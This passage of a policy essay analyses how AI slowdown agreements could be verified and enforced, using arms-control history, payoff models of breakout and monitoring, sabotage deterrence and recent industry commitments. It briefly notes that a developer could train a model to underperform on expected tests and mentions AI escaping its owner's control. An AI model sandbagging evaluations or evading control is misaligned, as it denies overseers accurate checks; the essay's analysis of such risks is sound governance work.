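Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a finished model meets a rule. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from researchers at Peking University and a China Telecom company, proposes a way to do this for language models. The developer first commits to a model, so that it cannot substitute another later. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them without revealing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its training data. In tests covering some of a model's operations, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took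 less than half a second.

This kind of proof is promising for verifying a limit on what models can do, but it cannot verify a limit on training because it contains no information about how much computing went into the model. Proving a whole training run this way still takes too much computing to be practical. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the kinds of test the developer expected.

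An inspector who is told only whether a test score is below a limit can still closely estimate the score if they can choose a new limit after each answer. Ten answers are enough to narrow the score to about a thousandth of its possible range. An agreement should therefore fix the limits and the number of questions in advance.

### Trade secrets

Companies face the same trade-off, although their main fear is that a rival will copy them. Baker and colleagues list models, algorithms and users' data among the AI industry's secrets. A court could not make a rival's engineers forget a training method they had learned from an inspection.

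Industry has changed the terms of a weapons treaty before. By the time countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, but factories throughout the economy used related technology. According to Vaynman and Volpe, companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Companies in the same country can require an evaluator to sign a contract and sue if it leaks their secrets, so a third-party evaluator should be easier to arrange between Anthropic and OpenAI than between the United States and China. The threat of a lawsuit is less effective when a secret is worth more than the evaluator could pay in damages.

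The leader usually has more to lose from inspections than a follower does. Suppose the leader loses 10t² and the follower 4t², where t is transparency. Deterrence still needs a transparency of 0.5, and restraint is worth 2 more than racing to each. Accepting inspections would then leave the leader 0.5 worse off and the follower 1 better off. If the follower gave up something worth between 0.5 and 1, perhaps by accepting a tighter limit on its own training, both would gain. Coe and Vaynman's model works the same way, in that a deal depends on the total gain and the two sides can bargain over how to divide it. But if both companies stood to lose 10t², no concession by one to the other could leave both better off, and they would need a less revealing way to inspect.

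## Planning the answer to a breach and the time left to give it

Detecting a breach achieves little if no response follows. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, January 1961) that a government tempted to cheat will consider how its rival would react to finding out. If it expects to talk the rival out of reacting, or to get by in spite of the reaction, even a very high chance of detection will not deter it.

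Iklé had already discussed four kinds of reaction in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for RAND: an outcry in world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short", a line Roberts (2001) quotes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. He thought sanctions would work better against cautious violators than against adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop the sanctions to protect other policies it cared about more.

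Merely restoring the old situation leaves a caught cheater no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the first payoff table, a caught cheater loses only what the agreement was worth to it (C − R). If C were 1.2 instead of 3, inspectors would have to catch 95% of breaches instead of half to deter cheating. Iklé therefore favoured measures that would leave the cheater worse off than before the agreement, but he saw that they require a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and accept the risk of fiercer military competition.

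### Two violations that took years to answer

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outward. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the Soviets had been building it for several years. The United States immediately called it a violation, but five years later the Pentagon was still leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the same newspaper's *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

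In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). That October, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into an international space research centre. On 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it was "an open violation of ABM" (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

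A threat to withhold other agreements seems to have worked. Asia Times reports that the United States made progress in nuclear arms talks depend on the radar, and Shevardnadze said the radar had made Washington wary of signing more agreements. But he also condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech, according to *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), so Soviet policy was changing for other reasons too. The same threat would have little effect on a government that wanted no further agreements.

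In the second case, the treaty collapsed. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In July 2014 the United States first accused Russia of breaking the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The State Department's final statement on the treaty, reprinted in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), traces the violation back to at least the mid-2000s.

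In December 2017 the United States set out a strategy to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty, so many observers were surprised when it decided to leave, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. President Trump announced the decision in October 2018. Russia's violation was not his only reason, as he also complained that the treaty did not bind China. In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and it left on 2 August, according to *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (Bugos, 2019).

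By then the Pentagon had asked for nearly $100 million to develop three missile systems that the treaty would have banned, according to the Arms Control Association. The American answer thus began about five years after the accusation and more than ten years after the violation, and it also released Russia from the ban.

The United States could take its time responding to breaches because neither a half-built radar nor a new cruise missile was going to decide the contest, but a secret AI project might decide one within months.

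### Racing again, sanctions and sabotage

The simplest answer to a breach is to resume the race. The injured side can do this alone, and the cheater loses the benefits of mutual restraint. The main objection is that the injured side may be too late, or may decide that a race is now too dangerous to join.

Sanctions avoid a race, but they need other countries' cooperation. For AI, the most obvious sanction is to cut off the cheater's supply of chips. Roberts points out that countries rarely unite against cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Even America's allies have often doubted its evidence of cheating. AI could be an exception if other countries thought a secret project might cause a worldwide disaster. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited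 sanctions with helping to change North Korea's mind in the 1990s, which is some evidence that they can work. But the chips a cheater already has will keep running, so sanctions are a poor answer to a project that is nearly finished.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher response in 2025. They expect rivals to sabotage the AI project of any state close to dominating the world through superintelligence, and they want to turn this danger into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would announce in advance how they would escalate, from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default.

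Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or its rivals wreck it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote this objection and reply that sabotage is useful even against a determined state. It shows how far the other side is willing to go and forces the state to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

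The first payoff table helps show when the objection is right. Suppose a state gets 0 if it is successfully sabotaged, the same as if it holds back alone. If its rival will race regardless, the state gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing without interference, so any chance of escaping sabotage makes racing worthwhile. If halting would instead bring mutual restraint, worth 3, sabotage deters a secret attempt as long as it succeeds at least 40% of the time. Sabotage is therefore much better suited to backing up an agreement than to replacing one.

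It is doubtful that sabotage could succeed that often. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would usually delay a project rather than stop it, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage because frontier projects need very large data centres and most AI companies have lax security.

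Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with MIRI about when to strike. They would treat fully automated AI research as a red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI thinks this could happen too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A rival would also need inspections to see the line being crossed, yet MAIM relies on the threat of attack to obtain those inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* stresses that MAIM requires states to act before a rival finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. States therefore need to know how far the rival has got.

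A mistake could start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that states may judge the balance of power differently because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its systems. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. Their reply is fair, but a government that publicly commits to sabotage will find it harder to back down when its evidence is weak.

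Some researchers at RAND prefer to make a rival's success less decisive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons as they appear. If such defences worked, they would lower T and give everyone longer to respond, though they would help less against an AI that escaped its owner's control.

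### How quickly a follower catches up

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until it is too late to respond. Gan calculates this window for a leading country and a follower six months behind, which have both agreed to stop improving their models for 36 months while they continue safety research. If the follower cheats, the window closes when the follower catches up with the leader's frozen models.

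The follower normally advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already learned. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches a leader that has stopped in

ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that relies entirely on its own research makes up a six-month gap in six months. One that gets 3.9 times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research needs about 12, because most of its speed comes from a source that dries up.

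Gan's main case assumes 12 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. Plan A's five-year pause is the kind of agreement Gan wants to test. Gan works backwards from the 12 months to find how much diffusion would make a six-month gap last that long. In the full model, where research speeds up as models improve, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress and close 10.6% of the gap each month, but nobody has measured either figure.

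The time left to respond to a breach shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips from its first day. To close the same gap between the two countries' models, the follower would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

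A fixed deadline for finding breaches can therefore become useless. Suppose inspectors promise to find any breach within a year, and the follower cheats in month 12. If the inspectors discover it ten months later, they will have met the deadline, but the follower will have caught up more than a month before that. An agreement could shorten the deadline over time, as the IAEA sets shorter deadlines for material that can be made into a bomb sooner. It could also limit new chips. If neither country could add to its stock during the pause, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

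### When a threat to race again is believable

Gan calculates the four payoffs by assuming that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control of the future at 4. The two countries split control equally if they make the same choice, while a country that breaks out successfully gets all of it. A catastrophe destroys both kinds of value.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Value without one | Cost | Payoff |
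|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause (C)** | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **It alone advances (T)** | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Both race (R)** | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **It alone pauses (S)** | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For example, C is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there is no monitoring.

When inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country can restart its own programme, for a payoff of R, or keep waiting, for a payoff of S. It will restart only if R is higher. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control. That half is worth 2, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and reduces the expected value of survival by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

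The threat to race would stop being credible if a race became too dangerous. With the other numbers unchanged, R falls below S once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. The follower could then advance openly, knowing that the leader would rather accept this than race. Fear of a catastrophe makes a pause more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier, because it can also remove the threat that deters a breach.

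### What deterrence needs and what both sides will pay

In Gan's model inspectors find breaches at random, at an average rate of m per month. More monitoring raises m, but it also costs each country 27 × m. Two limits on m determine how long the agreement can last:

1. The detection threshold for these payoffs is 32%, as before, so the follower's chance of escaping can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%.
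2. Its chance of escaping through a window of w months is e^(−mw). This is 68% when m × w is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
3. At the start w is 12, so m must be at least 0.383/12, or 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach.
4. The agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more to each country than a race. Neither will spend more than that on monitoring, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
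5. At this maximum, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

Month 18.9 of the pause is the last date both countries would still accept the agreement. At that point, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
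| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, inspectors would still have the technology to deter cheating, but inspections would cost so much that both countries would do better by racing.

Monitoring that is only just enough to deter a breakout still leaves an attempt with a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start would require an m of about 0.19, at a cost to each country of 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The most monitoring that is worth its cost to both countries gives only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in the 12-month window.

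### What moves the date

The date is sensitive to most of the inputs. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the main case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last date that works (month) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
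| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect. At half the cost, the agreement works until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. At double the cost, the agreement cannot begin, because deterrence would need a window of 13.8 months and the follower can catch up in 12.

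The main case assumes that the leader can restart the moment it learns of a breach. A two-month delay in restarting, perhaps because its researchers have moved to other work, brings the last date forward by eight months. This suggests a more modest use for sabotage, since an attack that held up the follower's project for two months would cancel out that delay.

Gan also estimates how much outside pressure would delay the follower. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at the leader's companies, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

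The safety research in the table is another term of the agreement. The follower normally learns half as much about safety as the leader, but under this term it commits to matching the leader for as long as both comply. This makes the pause safer without making a breakout safer, so C rises and cheating becomes less tempting. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the commitment cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, which lowers it to 6.8% and moves the last date to month 25.5.

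That step is optimistic, because the simulated cut is only 0.7 percentage points, while the cut in the payoff table is 3.2. Each percentage point adds about two months, so a cut of 0.7 points would move the date only to about month 20. Matched safety research would still be worth having, but it may extend the agreement by much less than the headline result suggests.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

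A follower with more chips of its own relies less on diffusion and catches up sooner. If diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, it needs 7.6 months to catch up at the start, and the agreement works only until month 2.5. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. In that case the agreement never works at the standard monitoring cost, though it could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

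For two countries with equally good models, drawing level means nothing, because they are level already. Gan instead asks how large a lead a cheater would need before an answer came too late. Suppose it must advance as far as a full-speed programme would in Δ months from the start. If w is the shortest window that still allows an agreement, 6.89 months here, the agreement works until month

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1)/(e^(γw) − 1)],

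where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. With research capacity doubling every year, γ is ln 2/12, or 0.058. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the date is month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never works, because the window is already shorter than 6.89 months on the first day.

Slower growth in compute would let the agreement last longer if a 12-month lead is decisive. If compute doubles every nine months instead of six, research capacity doubles every 18 months and γ falls to 0.039. By the formula, the agreement could then last until about month 17.1 instead of month 12.4. This calculation is not in Gan's paper, and it leaves all the other inputs unchanged, including the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. If a six-month lead is decisive, slower growth is not enough to sustain the agreement, because the window still starts at six months. In that case,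 halving the monitoring cost could sustain it until about month 11 by the same formula, even with compute doubling every six months.

The leader can cheat too, and in the main case the follower would then have a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4, the same as for equal rivals.

### How much to rely on these dates

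Gan presents the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and no evidence supports the values. The claim that the window shrinks as chips accumulate is much more reliable than any of the dates, because it holds in every version of the model that has a window. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so an agreement that passes the test can still fail if each country expects the other to cheat. The inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, which makes agreement look easier than it would be. On the other hand, the countries in the model decide only once at each review, whereas the prospect of renewing the agreement many times could make cheating less attractive.

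It is also unclear why the follower catching up should decide the outcome in the main case. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the race first, reaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in month 39.6. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for instance because the follower could use it to attack. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little from cheating and the leader would have much longer to respond.

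How much a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on what happens after the first country finishes. If its AI removes the danger from the other country's project, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk from 80% to 7%. If the other country carries on and its project stays dangerous, the risk after the same pause is 79%. Gan's main results depend on the first case, which is a very favourable assumption.

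The payoffs also assume that racing from the start brings a 40% risk of catastrophe, half the 80% in the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breach by restarting, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the standard monitoring cost, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

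Gan also tries a milder version of the scenario, in which a race brings a 28% risk. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement can last 18.9 months only if a race is dangerous enough that both countries will pay to avoid it, but not so dangerous that neither would dare to resume it.

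## Applying the tests to agreements between AI companies

No court can make a country comply with a treaty, but a government can punish a company that breaches an agreement, without any rival having to restart the race. California's SB 53 already requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is very little compared with what developers stand to gain. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

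There are also more players. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has an 80% chance of holding back. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 33%, and a single company racing may be enough to make the others race too.

Researchers often move between AI companies, and California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that would stop them from joining a competitor. They take know-how with them, which shortens any lead a company could gain by cheating. They also know what their former employer was doing, so a company will probably find it harder than a government to keep a large project secret.

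However, competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, a problem governments do not face when they sign a treaty.

### Safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race in which developers can follow safety precautions or ignore them. In every round they share the income from their current products, and the first to finish the race also wins a much larger prize. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe one saves that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. In each round, it also risks being found out and earning nothing from that round.

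In this evolutionary model, developers compare their earnings with those of others and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out their best reply. With the paper's main settings, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more than it does. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues calculate how often each kind takes over a population of 100.

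If the prize is close, it matters far more than the income from current products. We set C to 1, so two safe developers get 1 each. S is 0 because a safe developer loses to an unsafe one. If a lone unsafe developer avoids a disaster, it takes the whole prize instead of half, and does so s times as fast. T is therefore 2s times the chance of avoiding a disaster, and R is half of T. The table shows the results for s = 1.5.

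| Risk of disaster | C | T | R | S | Game | What most developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Ignoring safety |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Ignoring safety |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | Trust dilemma | Ignoring safety |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | Trust dilemma | Following safety precautions |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But imitation favours safety only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. At a risk of 78%, a developer needs to be 50% sure that its rival will be safe for safety to be its own better choice. At 70% it needs to be 82% sure, so the population drifts away from mutual safety even though both developers would prefer it.

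Between the two thresholds, regulation that pushes developers towards safety makes all of them better off. Above 78%, they choose safety without it. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm, because developers gain more from speed than they lose in disasters. When more than two developers compete in each race, regulation helps across a wider range and safety no longer prevails without it, because one unsafe developer can beat the rest.

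The claim about harm depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, and an extension that spreads the damage among the racers still leaves out the public. In the table's first row, each developer gains 0.2 when both ignore safety. That gain would disappear if every disaster also caused the public a loss of 1, as much as a developer earns by being safe. The public's losses would be far larger in the catastrophes that worry Amodei, so the model is a poor argument against regulating the most advanced AI. It is a better guide to ordinary products whose failures mainly hurt the company that made them.

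### When being found out costs too little

In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds, and products bring in a total of 4 per round. With a 60% risk of disaster, developers earn an average of 51 per round each if they all follow safety precautions. If only one ignores safety, it earns 61 per round when it is never caught and 60 when it is caught every time. Detection makes little difference because an exposed developer loses a little income but still wins the prize. Han and colleagues get the same result when an exposed developer also loses its product income from all later rounds.

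Being caught cutting corners would have to put the prize at risk. A detection probability of about one in six would then make safety a developer's better response to a rival that acts safely. For AI companies, this could mean that a developer caught cutting corners is barred from releasing the resulting model or using it to build the next one.

When the prize is a long way off, income from products matters more and detection has a stronger effect on developers' choices, sometimes too strong. With a 20% risk of disaster and no checks, both developers ignore safety and earn 1.6 each. If checks expose unsafe conduct half the time, safety becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, but both then earn only 1. The leading companies behave as though the prize is close, so the more relevant worry for them is that checks without serious consequences will be too weak.

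In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira later looked for a way to avoid regulating too much. In their model, developers choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely, and only signatories that break it are punished, either by one another or by an institution. When the prize could be won soon, this produced good outcomes in all the cases they examined.

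### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed in September 2026 to slow down in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
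3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs the whole industry to take part. The third had an early setback when President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

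Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He thinks they can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, C is higher than it was in 2023, but only for companies that use the time for safety research.

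In November, Amodei reported that work with embedded evaluators had begun, and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI research done by AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its postponed training run were voluntary first steps towards this.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed a slowdown in September, but it was less clear whether their companies were acting accordingly. On 29 September OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, Basu reports. On the same day Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may relieve some pressure from investors, but it does not limit development, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking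 at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Amodei's view of the game is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma. He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts better staff and its rivals copy it to compete. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would raise S, the payoff from holding back alone. The effect is plausible for evaluators and safety research, which cost a company relatively little. It is much less convincing for speed, because a company that falls far enough behind will lose recruits as well as customers. Amodei acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is very real and that his strategy works best for a company in the lead. His call for legislation also suggests that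 he does not expect good examples to be enough.

Anthropic's concessions so far are small and easy to reverse. It has given up some secrecy to evaluators but no capability, and it could drop its 14-day wait at any time. As with any small first cut, this limits its losses if nobody follows, but gives rivals little reason to treat the wait as a lasting change.

The evaluators are the strongest part of the plan. They are supposed to check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They could therefore look at research done by AI, which looks the same as ordinary business on power meters and in satellite images. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation, whereas bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers.

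For now, the evidence is also mostly about Anthropic. Evaluators inside the company can reassure its rivals that it is keeping its word, but they cannot tell Anthropic what the rivals are doing. That reassurance is enough only if the rivals are in a trust dilemma. Nobody has measured how often such evaluators would discover a breach. Until there is a law, a company that broke its promise would mainly damage its reputation.

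### Whether staff can talk to evaluators

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns will come from conversations. An engineer can mention that a team skipped a test, something the evaluator might not discover in months of reading records. A dispute at OpenAI is therefore important to the whole idea of embedding evaluators.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter,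 the researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts do not settle what happened. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even by well-meaning employees, but it can also use secrecy rules to silence them. Inspections can suffer whoever is right, because other employees will say less to an evaluator if they believe they could lose their jobs over the conversation.

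Suppose an evaluator finds 30% of breaches and staff independently report 40%. Together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%, which is above the 50% needed to deter a one-off breach with the payoffs from the first table. If fear cuts the share that staff report to 10%, the total falls to 37%, even though the evaluator has the same access to documents and computers.

SB 53 prohibits large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report grave dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator. An agreement that relies on embedded evaluators should therefore specify what staff may tell them and through which channel, and forbid companies from firing staff who use it. A company could still punish employees who passed the same information to a competitor or a newspaper. The evaluator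 would also need to be told promptly when a safety researcher leaves, and be free to interview that person.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

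- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. Models should not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

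The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord mentions that laws may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. It does not limit models' capability, computing power or the speed of development.

It originally had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors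 to 'monitor model safety'*), and there is no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

The Accord is a very weak answer to the race because no company has agreed to hold back. A company can comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it likes. The companies give up only some money, some staff time and a little privacy, so they have little temptation to break the agreement, though a company in a close race might still rush its tests or choose a lenient auditor.

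Each company's auditors report to its own board, and the Accord does not provide for sharing their findings with the other signatories. A company therefore cannot make its restraint depend on what auditors find at a rival. Withholding secrets such as the scores of unreleased models is sensible, but disclosing only whether each company passed or failed would reveal very little.

How likely an auditor is to report a failure depends on who chooses and pays it. Suppose a critical report would lose the auditor a client worth 10, while concealing a failure that later came to light would cost it 30 in lost business. Reporting the failure is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above one third. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. This is a good question, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and so has an interest in strict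 standards for the trade.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that auditors report more honestly when they are independent of the companies they audit. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. The researchers had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The 80% figure may not carry over to AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging a model's behaviour, but AI companies could copy the arrangement quite cheaply.

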